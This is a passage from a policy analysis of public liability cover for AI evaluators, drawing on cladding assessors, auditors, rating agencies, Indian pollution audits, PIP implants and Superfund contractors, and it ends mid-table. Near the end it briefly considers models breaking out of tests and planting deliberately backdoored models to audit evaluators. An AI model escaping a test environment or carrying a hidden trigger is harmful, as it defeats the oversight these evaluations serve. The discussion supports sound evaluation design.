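The government announced the scheme in February 2021. Assessors bought policies from SCOR UK, a private insurer, through an agent called MGAM that handled the administration, and the state reinsured all of SCOR's liabilities under those policies. This resembles the state reinsurance described earlier, except that the private insurer kept none of the risk. SCOR therefore had much less reason than an ordinary insurer to worry about careless assessors, and the government had to find other ways to control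 quality.

It did this mainly by limiting who could join. An assessor had to be on a register kept by RICS or the Institution of Fire Engineers, and RICS members first had to pass a training programme. Assessors also had to follow PAS 9980, a published method for judging the fire risk of external walls, and the scheme audited their work against it. AI evaluators have no such agreed method, so an auditor would find it much harder to tell whether an evaluation was good enough to cover.

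An assessor paid one premium per building, based on its height, and didn't have to renew the policy each year. The policy covered claims over a faulty assessment, even if they arrived years later, and the cost of defending them. According to RICS, the assessor also had to hold at least £1 million of public liability insurance, which pays when someone is hurt or property is damaged during a visit. The state thus covered mistaken reports and left accidents on site to private insurers. A scheme for AI evaluators that copied this division would cover claims over a careless conclusion about a model, but not claims over damage the model did to someone else's computers during a test.

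In June 2022 a minister told the UK Parliament that the government would have to accept an unlimited contingent liability for the scheme, because possible claims had no cap, although the number of buildings limited the risk in practice. Government actuaries estimated that claims would cost about £100 million. Premiums were supposed to cover the full cost, so that taxpayers would pay nothing.

#### Why it closed early

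The scheme's first policies went on sale on 26 September 2022, more than 19 months after its announcement. *Enabling flat sales in high rise buildings*, from the Government Actuary's Department, describes work on the scheme's design and pricing from 2020 onwards. In October 2021, eight months after the announcement, a minister told a member of Parliament only that work was continuing, according to the UK Parliament's *Buildings* (2021).

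Intelligent Insurer's *SCOR joins forces with MGAM on new government backed PI initiative* reported at the time that the government planned to keep the scheme open for five years, after which it expected private insurers to return. The scheme closed after 13 months, on 30 October 2023. By then, the government's research had found that assessors could buy wider cover on the open market at a competitive price.

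MHCLG's *EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance Scheme* (2025), a notice to Parliament from the housing ministry, reports that assessors bought fewer policies than officials had expected and that the state can now lose at most £70 million. The earlier £100 million was a forecast of actual claims, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But since the maximum loss is now smaller than the original forecast, sales must have been far below what officials had planned for.

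Low sales reduced the risk, but they also made premiums a less reliable way to cover claims. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose one assessment in 100 leads to a £1 million claim, so the fair premium is £10,000. If the scheme sells 5,000 policies, it collects £50 million and can expect about 50 claims, which cost the same amount. If it sells 50, it collects £500,000 and will probably face no claims, but a single one would cost twice that. MHCLG accepts that premiums can't cover the full cost as intended, and public money will have to pay for any claims beyond them. A scheme for a few dozen AI evaluators would face the same problem from the start.

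Ministers closed this scheme after 13 months of sales, almost four years ahead of schedule. That helps answer the fear that temporary cover becomes permanent. But the policies last 15 years, so the state could still face claims until 2038.

#### Did it bring the insurers back?

MHCLG says government action "helped to get the market moving again". The timing partly fits, since assessors were still short of cover when the scheme opened but no longer were a year later.

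But the ministry's own account makes a large effect unlikely. It attributes the low sales to improving market conditions, which suggests that private insurers were already returning while the scheme was on sale. Insurers can't have learned much from the scheme's claims either, because it sold few policies and was open for little more than a year, and a mistake about a wall may take many years to be discovered. That matters for the Oxford proposal because the infant-industry case for public cover depends on insurers learning from the early claims.

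Other changes could explain the recovery. Assessors now had a published method to follow, which gave insurers a clearer idea of what careful work looks like. The government had also persuaded lenders to rely less on the forms, which reduced the need for cover. Insurance prices also change for reasons unrelated to any one kind of work, and MHCLG mentions better access to professional indemnity insurance generally. The scheme may have encouraged insurers in ways that sales figures don't capture, for example by showing that the government's actuaries thought they could price the risk. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the scheme, and it probably arrived too late to achieve most of what ministers had wanted.

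The decision was still defensible, because ministers couldn't know in 2021 that insurers would return, and flat owners would have badly needed the scheme if they hadn't. The scheme was a form of insurance for the government too, and insurance can be worth having even when the loss it covers never happens. Its main fault was the delay, since the shortage did its damage in the months after ministers had announced the cover but before assessors could buy it.

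The same delay would be worse for AI evaluators. The longest period that Thurnherr and colleagues had in mind ends in January 2029. If a government announced a scheme in January 2027 and took as long as the British one did, evaluators could first use it in August 2028, five months before that period ends. A simpler scheme could start sooner. Because there are so few evaluators, a finance ministry could sign an indemnity with each of them without using a private insurer, but it would lose the insurer's help in handling claims.

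In the cladding case, British officials knew which professionals lacked insurance, for which work, and who was waiting for it. This also suggests that a government should first gather the equivalent facts about AI evaluators. The field is so small that the government could do this within weeks by asking each evaluator, in confidence, what insurers had quoted, which contracts it had turned down and what indemnities it had signed. It should ask the same questions of testing companies, universities and accounting firms that have stayed out, because their reasons for staying out matter most.

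## Does liability make evaluators more careful?

The moral hazard objection assumes that evaluators take more care when a mistake could cost them money. AI evaluation is too new to test this assumption, but economists have studied what happened when governments changed the liability of company auditors and credit rating agencies, which are also paid to judge other organisations. A trial in India changed who paid pollution auditors and who checked their work, but not their liability. Another relevant case is the lawsuits over PIP's breast implants, where many years passed between a certifier's mistake and the courts' final judgment.

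### Auditors who gained protection

Company auditors check whether a business's published accounts are accurate, and investors who lose money sometimes sue the auditors. In 1995 the US Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which reduced this threat to audit firms. Lee and Mande, Francis and Krishnan, Choi and colleagues, and Geiger and colleagues studied its effects. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, point out that these studies had no group of audit firms that the Act left untouched, so they could only compare auditors before and after it. All the major American audit firms also became limited liability partnerships (LLPs) at about the same time, which protected their partners' personal wealth. It is therefore virtually impossible to tell which of the two changes was responsible for any difference in how auditors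 behaved after 1995.

Britain is a better test. The number of open claims against its six largest audit firms rose from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993, insurers became unwilling to cover auditors, and the profession lobbied for protection. From 2001 the law let audit firms become limited liability partnerships (LLPs). Suppose a firm with $50 million loses a $150 million lawsuit. In an ordinary partnership, all the partners may have to pay the other $100 million from their own savings, whereas in an LLP only the negligent partner risks losing personal wealth.

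Some audit firms switched to limited liability partnerships (LLPs) and others didn't, partly because an LLP has to publish its own accounts. Lennox and Li compared 38 firms that switched with 57 that kept unlimited liability, using 392,987 audits from 1999 to 2008. They measured how each switching firm's audits changed and subtracted the change at the other firms over the same years. Audit quality can't be observed directly, so they used indirect measures, such as how often auditors withheld a clean opinion and whether clients' accounts contained the unusual adjustments companies use to make their profits look better. They found no significant change in any of these measures, or in audit fees. When Japanese audit firms made the same switch, fees rose and fewer partners signed each audit, but the usual measures of quality again didn't change.

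The British firms took on riskier clients after the switch. Listed companies are riskier to audit because their investors are more likely to sue. Before the switch, they made up 1.6% of an average switching firm's clients and 5.8% of its fees. Afterwards those shares rose by about 0.6 and 2.7 percentage points, compared with firms that didn't switch. This is encouraging for supporters of public cover, because auditors with less to lose accepted riskier work and their audits got no worse by any measure that Lennox and Li tried. But listed companies need an auditor by law, so firms were probably taking these clients from one another, and the result doesn't show that protection led to any additional audits.

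Firms also chose whether to switch. If those that switched were also improving their training, that could have hidden a fall in care. Lennox and Li's method removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, but not of changes made at the same time as the switch.

A bigger problem for the comparison with AI is that the British reform left much of the liability in place. A firm could still lose everything it owned in a lawsuit, and a negligent partner could still lose their house. Partners had less reason to monitor their colleagues but more reason to be careful with their own audits, since good work now protected their savings. Full public cover for AI evaluators would protect both the organisation and the careless individual.

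Research by Firth and colleagues on Chinese audits between 2000 and 2004, which Lennox and Li describe, comes closer to that situation. Some Chinese audit firms were companies, which limited the liability of even negligent partners. These firms criticised clients' accounts in their formal opinions less often than partnerships with unlimited liability did. That supports the moral hazard objection, but the two kinds of firm may have differed in other ways, and Lennox and Li suggest that other safeguards of audit quality were weaker in China than in Britain.

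AI evaluators are typically companies or non-profits, so their staff's savings are usually already protected from lawsuits. Government cover would instead protect the organisation's money. The 1995 American reform also protected audit firms' money, so it is the more relevant change, but the evidence on its effects is the hardest to interpret.

### Rating agencies after the Dodd-Frank Act

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave high grades to many mortgage-based investments that then failed. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised the agencies' liability. Until then, an investor had to show that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate, and few cases reached trial. Under the Act, the investor only has to show that the agency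 knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The Act also made it easier for the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to punish agencies.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) looked for signs that the Act had improved ratings of American corporate bonds. It compared 18,606 rating announcements from before the Act with 8,019 from the two years after it, allowing for differences in the companies' finances. The odds that a bond received a low, "speculative" grade were 1.19 times as high after the Act. The odds of a false warning, meaning a speculative grade on a bond that didn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high, and the probability of one rose by about 14 percentage points.

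Investors also reacted less to the agencies' downgrades. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the Act and 0.65% after it. Share prices also fell less around downgrades after the Act. The bond market's response to upgrades did not change.

Dimitrov and colleagues attribute these results to the one-sided threat that agencies face. Investors may sue if a highly rated company defaults, but hardly anyone sues because a poorly rated company paid its debts. An AI evaluator could face the same imbalance. Suppose it thinks a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and it would owe £5 million if it approved a dangerous model. Approval would cost it £100,000 on average. A warning would cost it nothing unless the developer took its business elsewhere, even if the warning caused a needless delay that cost the developer £20 million. The evaluator would therefore issue the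 warning. If it did so for nearly every model, regulators would learn to ignore its warnings and couldn't pick out the few it really believed.

Agencies also became more cautious about upgrades. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) found that once a company's accounts supported an upgrade, agencies took more quarters to grant it than they had before the Act. They may have been checking more thoroughly, or they may have been afraid to be the first to say something favourable. Agencies also refused to let companies quote their ratings in official filings once the Act made them liable for those ratings as experts. The SEC had to suspend that rule for asset-backed securities after the market froze.

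The evidence on false warnings is weaker than the 1.84 figure makes it seem. The Act covered all the agencies, so there is again no unaffected group for comparison, and the economy was recovering from a deep recession. The raw share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%. The increase appears only after adjusting for the improvement in companies' finances, so it depends on that adjustment being right. Calling these grades "false" is also harsh, since most speculative bonds survive a year even when the agency has judged the risk correctly. The weaker response to downgrades doesn't depend on this definition, so it is better evidence that the ratings had become less informative.

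Differences between industries give this explanation some support. The odds of a false warning rose about eightfold in industries where Fitch, the smaller rival of Moody's and Standard & Poor's, had its lowest market share, and by about a third elsewhere. The two larger agencies had more future business to lose where they faced less competition, so they had more reason to protect their reputations there. A general economic recovery wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

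But these bonds could hardly have shown the main benefit Congress wanted, fewer missed dangers, because none of them defaulted within a year of receiving a good grade. The failures that led to the Act involved mortgage-based investments, which Dimitrov and colleagues did not study. For AI, a missed danger could do far more harm than a false warning, so some increase in false warnings might be acceptable if it meant fewer misses. The ratings evidence can't show whether liability would have that effect.

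The imbalance may also be reversed for AI evaluators, since a developer will often have a stronger claim against an evaluator than an injured stranger would. An evaluator that mostly fears a claim from its client will be tempted to give reassuring findings. If public cover paid only strangers' claims, the developer would remain the main threat, and that temptation could increase.

### Better checks on pollution auditors

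Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtiest factories to submit a yearly pollution audit by an outside firm. The factory chose the auditor and paid it, usually less than the measurements would have cost. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years.

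The researchers randomly assigned about half the factories to the new system. Each of these factories had to use an auditor the researchers had picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund, compared with the 24,000 rupees that other factories paid on average. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose figures best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

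Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system reduced such false reports by 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, that drop would move a factory from 50th to about 42nd out of 100, counting from the cleanest. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator kept its toughest penalties for them.

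Even before the trial, the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports, but it did little to check their work, so the threat was weak. The trial did not change the auditors' legal liability, so it is good evidence that evaluators can become much more accurate without a greater risk of being sued. It is weaker evidence that a government could safely remove liability if it introduced similar checks, because the auditors kept whatever liability they had.

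The trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. If higher pay had been the only change, an auditor could have secretly returned the extra money to the factory, and a reputation for leniency would still have brought in clients if the only change had been repeat readings. A government that copied the repeat tests but let AI developers go on choosing and paying their evaluators shouldn't expect the same result.

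Two differences make the lesson harder to apply to AI. First, Gujarat's auditors often reported numbers they knew were false, while an AI evaluator is more likely to miss something in good faith. Financial incentives can make people more willing to report what they find, but can't always help them find it. Second, pollution is easy to measure again. The engineers used the same methods as the auditors and typically visited ten days later. AI evaluators have no such shared methods, so two careful teams could disagree about a model without either being clearly wrong.

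### Nineteen years from mistake to judgment

TÜV Rheinland faced the threat of a lawsuit throughout its work for PIP. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, the certifier inspected the manufacturer 13 times between 1997 and 2010 and never reported a breach of the rules.

The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, agreed that a mismatch between PIP's production and its gel purchases should have prompted TÜV Rheinland to visit without warning. PIP was supposed to fill its implants with an approved gel called Nusil, but in 2004 it made about 20,000 implants and bought no Nusil. Its staff had hidden their purchases of the unapproved gel, but the Nusil records were genuine, and TÜV Rheinland's auditors examined the purchasing department that November. An unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when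 they knew that auditors were coming.

TÜV Rheinland argued that an auditor could not have found the mismatch at a glance, but would have had to pick out one gel from everything PIP bought, work out how much the implants needed, and allow for old stock. It said it had no duty to do this unless something had already raised suspicion. It also told the court that PIP's reported rupture rate had stayed close to the average for other manufacturers until late 2009.

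French courts took most of a decade to decide who was right. In 2013 the Toulon court awarded about 1,700 women a first payment of €3,400 each, and TÜV Rheinland paid out €5.8 million. When an appeal court cleared the company in 2015, the women faced having to repay the money, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. In January 2017 the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 other claimants, according to DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017). In October 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 decision. The appeal judges should have asked whether PIP's accounts would have revealed the mismatch, according to an answer given in France's Assemblée nationale.

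The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) was the first appeal court to hold the certifier liable, eleven years after the fraud came to light. Three months later the appeal court in Paris also held it liable, but only for the period from September 2006, which excluded several hundred of the roughly 2,500 women in that case. A third appeal court, in Versailles, rejected claims by more than 200 women living in Sweden.

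In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had been at fault, but overturned parts of the Aix and Paris judgments and all of the Versailles judgment. The Aix judges had made the company responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although PIP didn't start using the unapproved gel until late 2002 and the auditors couldn't have noticed the mismatch before November 2004. The appeal court in Lyon must decide the remaining issues. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that the parties could appeal against the Lyon judgments too.

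The company won almost everywhere else. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour, the last of which became final in autumn 2023, and says courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. The company expected the French proceedings to continue. In 2004, a certifier would have had little basis for estimating what a careless audit might cost it.

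Delay also weakens the incentive to be careful. More than 18 years passed between the November 2004 audit and the ruling that confirmed the fault. At 5% interest, a £5 million payment due in 18 years is worth about £2 million today. In the earlier example, a firm chose the thorough test only if it stood to lose at least £2.5 million. A delay this long could therefore lead even a rich evaluator to choose the basic test, unless the court added interest for those years. The managers who decide how much to spend on a test may also have left long before anyone pays for their mistake.

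One certifier's history shows that a large company with a great deal to lose can still miss an important clue, and that a legal penalty may come so late that it has little influence on the original decision. It can't show how careful the certifier would have been with no liability at all. Perhaps the certifier would have made fewer visits or asked fewer questions.

Large damages would also be harder for a small evaluator to survive. In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If 20,000 women received that much, the total would be about €331 million. TÜV Rheinland could probably survive that, since its *2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports revenue of €2.98 billion. It has also paid lawyers in several countries for over a decade, whereas an AI evaluator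 with a few dozen staff might run out of money before the first appeal.

### When errors are rare, hard to trace and very large

The women in the PIP case had some advantages that victims of an AI system may lack. They could find out who made their implants, a certificate named the organisation that checked the manufacturer, and a criminal investigation reconstructed what PIP bought and when. Someone who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud may never learn which model the criminals used, let alone who tested it. If liability had such an uncertain effect on TÜV Rheinland, it probably does even less to make AI evaluators careful about harm to strangers.

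Other mistakes are easier to trace. When a model breaks out of a test and damages a company's servers, the company may identify the evaluator from computer logs within days. A developer whose secrets leak knows which outsiders had access to them. Evaluators can expect these claims to come sooner and succeed more often, so liability gives them a stronger reason to secure their test environments and protect confidential files. Public cover for leaks and accidents during tests is therefore more likely to make evaluators careless than cover for dangers they failed to spot.

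The judgment-proof problem returns when errors are very large. Lennox and Li cite a 2006 estimate that an award of €30 million to €40 million could bring down one of Britain's smaller audit firms. Many AI evaluators are even smaller, so raising damages above that level wouldn't make them more careful.

Even without liability, evaluators might be careful partly to protect their reputations. Lennox and Li suggest this as a reason why British auditors kept up their standards after the switch, and an evaluator known for missing dangers should find it hard to get work or donations. But clients and donors can't punish a mistake they never hear about. If an evaluator's errors are discovered only once in many years, its reputation will depend mostly on other things, such as how well it writes or how pleasant it is to work with.

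Repeat tests can expose mistakes before anyone is harmed, which neither lawsuits nor reputation can reliably do. But dangerous models may be uncommon, so it could take many repeat tests to tell a careless firm from a careful one. In the worked example, the basic test missed a danger in 10% of evaluations and the thorough test in 4%. If a second team repeated 20 evaluations by a careless firm and 20 by a careful one, and caught every danger, it would expect to find two misses by the first firm and about one by the second. That difference is too small to be a fair reason to cut a firm's pay. In Gujarat, almost a third of readings were false, so a much smaller sample was enough to reveal a problem.

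Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from the economist Rahman that could help. An employer can secretly change the thing an inspector monitors and see whether the inspector reports the change. For AI, a government institute could train a model to behave dangerously under certain conditions and give it to evaluators mixed in with ordinary models. The worked example assumed that a fifth of untested models would cause damage, so the basic test misses half of the dangers and the thorough test misses a fifth. Over 20 planted dangers, the careless firm using the basic test would miss about ten and the careful firm using the thorough test about four, a difference large enough to act on.

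Planted dangers also have limits as a test of evaluators. Evaluators would work harder on a model if they guessed it was a test, so the institute would need the developers' help to make the test models look like real products. The institute can also plant only the dangers it has thought of, so an evaluator that finds all of them could still miss one that nobody has imagined.

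## Has temporary public cover ended in other industries?

Thurnherr and colleagues think that public help for evaluators should last two to four years. The British scheme for cladding assessors closed early, but so few assessors had joined that hardly anyone had a reason to defend it. Withdrawing cover is harder once an industry relies on it. The US government faced that problem with contractors who clean up hazardous waste, and its auditors followed the scheme closely. This section also covers nuclear power, spaceflight and community health centres more briefly. These schemes were included because they are well known and aren't a representative sample, so the share that ended isn't an estimate of the odds that a new one will end.

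The same cases are relevant to another objection to public cover, that free government protection takes away the customers private insurers need. If it does, temporary cover could delay the private market meant to replace it.

### Why Congress covered hazardous-waste contractors

Superfund, created in 1980, is the US federal programme for cleaning up the country's worst hazardous-waste sites. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it and hires private contractors to investigate the sites, design remedies and carry them out. A careless contractor can contaminate a nearby well, and people who drink from it may not fall ill for decades.

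Insurers once covered pollution under ordinary business policies, and in the 1970s some sold special policies for it. By the mid-1980s most had stopped. The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on the Indemnification of Contractors Performing Environmental Restoration* (1993) attributes this mainly to insurers' fear that new environmental laws and court rulings had widened their liability. Insurers had little data on their pollution losses. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked for it, they replied that they didn't record those claims separately.

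EPA had been indemnifying its contractors since 1980 under its general purchasing powers, for losses above the first $1 million. The contractors worried that the promise might not hold up, because no law expressly authorised it and nobody had set money aside for it. In 1986 Congress dealt with both complaints in section 119 of the Superfund law. The section freed contractors from strict liability under federal law, so that they would owe damages only if they had been at least negligent. It also let the government indemnify them for negligence, but not for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, and made the Superfund the source of the money.

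Congress attached conditions to the indemnities, which are reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 9619*. The government could indemnify a contractor only if adequate insurance wasn't available at a fair price and the contractor had made "diligent efforts" to find some. A contractor working at several sites had to look for insurance again before starting work at each site. Every agreement had to include a deductible and a maximum payment. The section has no sunset clause, but Congress told GAO to report by September 1989 on whether contractors needed the indemnities. Cover was therefore supposed to shrink as insurers returned, which is consistent with infant-industry reasoning.

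The contractors resemble AI evaluators in several ways. Many took samples and judged how dangerous a site was before anyone cleaned it up. Their tests could also do harm, and at several sites the contractor made groundwater contamination worse by drilling wells to study it. They faced claims that were rare, slow to appear and possibly far larger than their assets, and insurers couldn't estimate the odds.

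The main difference is that EPA usually hired the contractors itself. An AI evaluator hired by a developer is more like a contractor hired by the company that polluted the site, and Congress was much less generous to those contractors. Before indemnifying one, the government had to determine how much indemnity the polluter could afford to provide. The government would then pay only after the contractor had exhausted its claims against every polluter taking part in the clean-up. By 1989, polluters were cleaning up about 75 sites, but only one of their contractors had asked for a federal indemnity, and EPA had refused.

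### How conditional cover became automatic

By June 1989 EPA had signed over 1,000 indemnity agreements, according to GAO's *Superfund* (1989). About 970 of them protected contractors and subcontractors at sites where EPA managed the work. Nobody had yet made a claim under any of them. EPA had paid $8,000 in legal costs under the older, pre-1986 indemnities, and four lawsuits involving them were pending.

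The agreements differed greatly from what Congress had described. EPA put the same indemnity clause into all its main clean-up contracts, and contractors paid nothing for it. EPA decided that insurance was generally unavailable instead of checking what each firm could buy. Its guidance gave contractors 30 days after receiving the indemnity to show that they had looked for insurance, but EPA didn't enforce this requirement. The guidance also required three offices to take part in approving each indemnity, but only about eight requests went through that process, all from contractors working for states.

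EPA also did not set a maximum payment. It argued that the limit was the Superfund's uncommitted balance, about $1.3 billion in March 1989. GAO replied that this made the requirement to set a maximum meaningless, since one large claim could use up money meant for clean-ups. EPA did set a deductible of $100,000, but some older contracts had required the contractor to pay the first $1 million.

EPA had understandable reasons for some of this. It said it didn't want to set an arbitrary limit, and few contractors had answered its request for figures on past claims. Its purchasing staff were also busy updating contracts. But giving cover to everyone was easier than deciding who needed it, and the people who benefited had no reason to object. A company that advised EPA on its indemnity policy also held two large contracts that the policy protected. GAO didn't accuse the company of bias but objected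 to the conflict of interest, and EPA restricted the company's role.

Few contractors had the indemnity when it required an application. Those working for states under agreements with EPA were eligible, but the state had to submit a request with evidence that the contractor qualified. Of 109 main contracts of this kind, 98 had no federal indemnity. Some of those contractors may have had protection from the state instead, and others may have found the paperwork too much trouble. Even so, cover was nearly universal at EPA's own sites but applied to only about one in ten of these contracts, which suggests that take-up is a poor measure of need when cover is free and automatic.

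### Whether the contractors needed it

Contractors told GAO that they wouldn't work on Superfund sites without an indemnity, or would be reluctant to. To compare this with what they did in practice, GAO asked 14 of EPA's main contractors, which together held contracts worth $4.7 billion, about similar work for polluters. Six did at least some of it without an indemnity, four did it only if the polluter indemnified them, and four refused it. GAO had found these firms through trade associations that wanted the indemnities, so it was unlikely to have picked the firms least worried about liability.

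The firms said they worked without cover only where there was little risk. GAO didn't measure the risk of each job, but pointed out that the sites were on the national list of the most dangerous ones.

EPA's own survey of the 50 states, in October 1988, provides broader evidence. It asked whether states had trouble hiring qualified contractors:

| State's legal position | Number of states | Reported some difficulty hiring |
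|---|---|---|
| Could indemnify the contractor | 8 | 0 |
| Could require the contractor to indemnify the state | 13 | 5 |
| Neither | 29 | 2 |

Forty-three states reported no difficulty. Lack of an indemnity seems to have deterred few contractors, since 27 of the 29 states in the last row could hire without one. Requiring contractors to protect their client may have deterred more, since five of the 13 states that did so reported difficulty. That sample is small, and those states may have differed in other ways. But if harsh contracts also keep new AI evaluators away, a government could restrict the clauses that developers may demand, without promising to pay any damages itself.

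The Department of Defense surveyed large companies responsible for contaminated sites. None of the 17 that replied gave its contractors broad indemnities, and most required contractors to indemnify the company for the contractors' own negligence.

GAO concluded that EPA might be able to reduce or drop its indemnities and still find enough contractors. It recommended that EPA test this by inviting bids with little or no indemnity and offering more only if no qualified firm responded.

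### How the cover ended

EPA proposed new rules in October 1989, a month after GAO's report. Most outside comments were hostile. Contractors thought the proposed $50 million maximum was too low, and a large majority of those who commented wanted $200 million or $250 million to protect them from a catastrophic claim. None supplied data to support those figures, and all sides agreed that Superfund had never had such a claim. EPA hired a mediator in 1990 to interview the parties.

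Two years after GAO's first report, its *Superfund* (1991) found that EPA was still giving almost all its contractors unlimited indemnities and still didn't know whether the contractors were looking for insurance. Senior managers at EPA couldn't agree on the right amount of cover. Meanwhile, about 30 contracts with unlimited indemnities had expired, so EPA had lost the chance to negotiate a limit on what it might owe under them.

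In January 1993, EPA's *Superfund Response Action Contractor Indemnification* made contracts without an indemnity the normal practice. EPA would offer an indemnity only if it had received too few qualified bids and could link the shortage to the lack of cover. It would then invite bids again. Contractors who already had unlimited indemnities had to accept a cap and a higher deductible, or EPA would terminate their contracts. EPA described its power to indemnify contractors as "a temporary vehicle", although Congress had given the power no end date.

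In the months that followed, EPA awarded 20 design and construction contracts without indemnities, worth about $104 million in total. Each attracted enough competition by EPA's standards. The Department of Defense also attracted bidders, though it had never indemnified its own clean-up contractors under these powers. Of the 78 invitations to bid on which it had figures, only two drew as few as two responses, and most drew ten or more.

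The collapse in bidding that contractors had predicted did not happen, but some firms were unhappy. About half the comments on a planned $1.1 billion Air Force contract raised the lack of an indemnity, and Bechtel and Ebasco, two of the country's largest engineering companies, said the risk was too great. The Department of Defense acknowledged that it couldn't easily identify firms that had decided not to bid, so it might have been missing some that would have done better work for less money. Much of the most hazardous construction also had yet to be done in 1993.

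A New Jersey law allowing the state to indemnify clean-up contractors took effect in 1986 and expired in 1990. The state saw no fall in competition afterwards, although a few firms stopped bidding and gave the lack of an indemnity as one reason. One later tender received 16 bids, even though the sites were unspecified and firms couldn't judge the risk in advance. New Jersey passed another indemnity law in 1992 but had not used it by late 1993.

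Superfund contractors may have needed cover at first. EPA indemnified them from the start, so nobody knows how many would have entered the field in the early 1980s without it. By 1993 they had years of experience and clients to keep, and a supporter of temporary cover could argue that it had helped them get established and was no longer needed. But most states were hiring contractors without indemnities by 1988, five years before EPA stopped offering them by default. If EPA's cover was useful early on, it lasted longer than necessary.

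The government's recorded costs were small. By November 1993, EPA had dealt with five claims. Two had cost about $285,000 together, mostly in legal fees, and the other three had cost less than $100,000 so far. But these early figures don't establish what the promises eventually cost, because pollution can take 10 to 30 years to affect people's health. In a statement reproduced in the National Academies' *Contracting for Environmental Studies*, the Hazardous Waste Action Coalition, the contractors' trade association, warned that lawsuits might not arrive until many years after the work.

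The government's existing promises also stayed in force after it decided to stop making new ones. Under the 1993 rules, a renegotiated indemnity lasted for the length of the contract plus ten years. Some of EPA's main contracts ran from 1988 to 1998, so the government could have faced claims under them until 2008. If a government covered AI evaluators on the same terms for four years from January 2027, it could owe money for mistakes in their work until 2041.

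The indemnity provisions are still in the US Code, as PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §9619* shows, so EPA could use them again if bidders stayed away. This may have made the cover easier to end, since officials didn't have to be certain that they would never need it again.

Ending cover also moved risk to the people whom contractors might injure. The Department of Defense noted that most clean-up contractors couldn't survive a large claim without insurance or an indemnity, so an injured person might receive nothing. It called this an "often overlooked" social cost. A government that judges success by the number of bidders will miss this cost, because the people who may go uncompensated aren't bidders.

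### Did the indemnities keep private insurers away?

Superfund discouraged contractors from buying insurance. In 1989 GAO found only three insurers that would cover some of the pollution risk. They offered at most $5 million of cover a year, and premiums could reach a third of the maximum payout. One would charge an engineering firm up to $300,000 for $1 million of cover, while EPA offered the same firm unlimited cover for free. A contractor who found affordable insurance might also lose the right to the free indemnity.

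But the indemnities can't have caused the original shortage. Insurers had withdrawn from tens of thousands of businesses that handled hazardous materials, including chemical producers and waste transporters, and EPA was indemnifying only a small fraction of them. Contractors working for polluters had no federal indemnity, yet they also had trouble buying insurance.

It is harder to tell whether EPA slowed the recovery. GAO called the effect "unclear". It thought Congress's rule requiring contractors to look for insurance could have stimulated the market by increasing demand, and that EPA may have wasted this opportunity by not enforcing the rule. But insurers' main complaint was that they couldn't estimate the risk, and more customers wouldn't have solved that. EPA agreed with the critics in 1993, when it argued that private insurance would grow once it no longer had to compete with generous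 federal cover.

The timing is some evidence against a strong effect. Two market surveys from March and April 1992, cited by the Department of Defense, found that contractors could buy up to $10 million of cover per claim, twice the 1989 maximum. EPA had not yet issued its new rules, and GAO had found a few months earlier that almost all of EPA's contractors still had unlimited indemnities. So the private market grew while public cover was at its most generous, though it might have grown faster without that cover.

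By late 1993, EPA had approved the purchase of about 50 private policies for its contractors. Most provided less than $5 million of cover. Policies that covered several large contracts at once had the best terms. One type provided $30 million of cover, including for claims made up to ten years after the work, and cost 2% to 2.5% of the value of the contracts. The Department of Defense thought bargaining power explained these terms better than any saving from insuring in bulk. Small evaluators might therefore get a better price by negotiating with insurers as a group.

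Several things could have brought the insurers back. Congress had freed contractors from strict federal liability in 1986, which made them safer to insure. Insurance markets also move in cycles. And the government was still paying for much of the protection, because many clean-up contracts reimbursed the contractor's reasonable insurance costs. The government had partly moved from promising to pay claims to paying premiums, which has the advantage of a known yearly cost.

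Insurers probably learned very little from claims under the public scheme, although the infant-industry argument depends on such learning. In its first three years or so, section 119 produced over 1,000 agreements and no claims. The Department of Defense reported in 1993 that insurers were selling policies but, with no claims history, were still unsure what to charge. This fits Weil's view that insurers can enter a market before they have good data, although these insurers protected themselves with narrow policies. Most policies paid only for claims made while the policy was in force, which was little help against an illness that might appear 20 years later.

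### Nuclear power, spaceflight and health centres

In the other industries, governments had different reasons for stepping in, and most of the cover has lasted longer:

| Who received cover | Why the government stepped in | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
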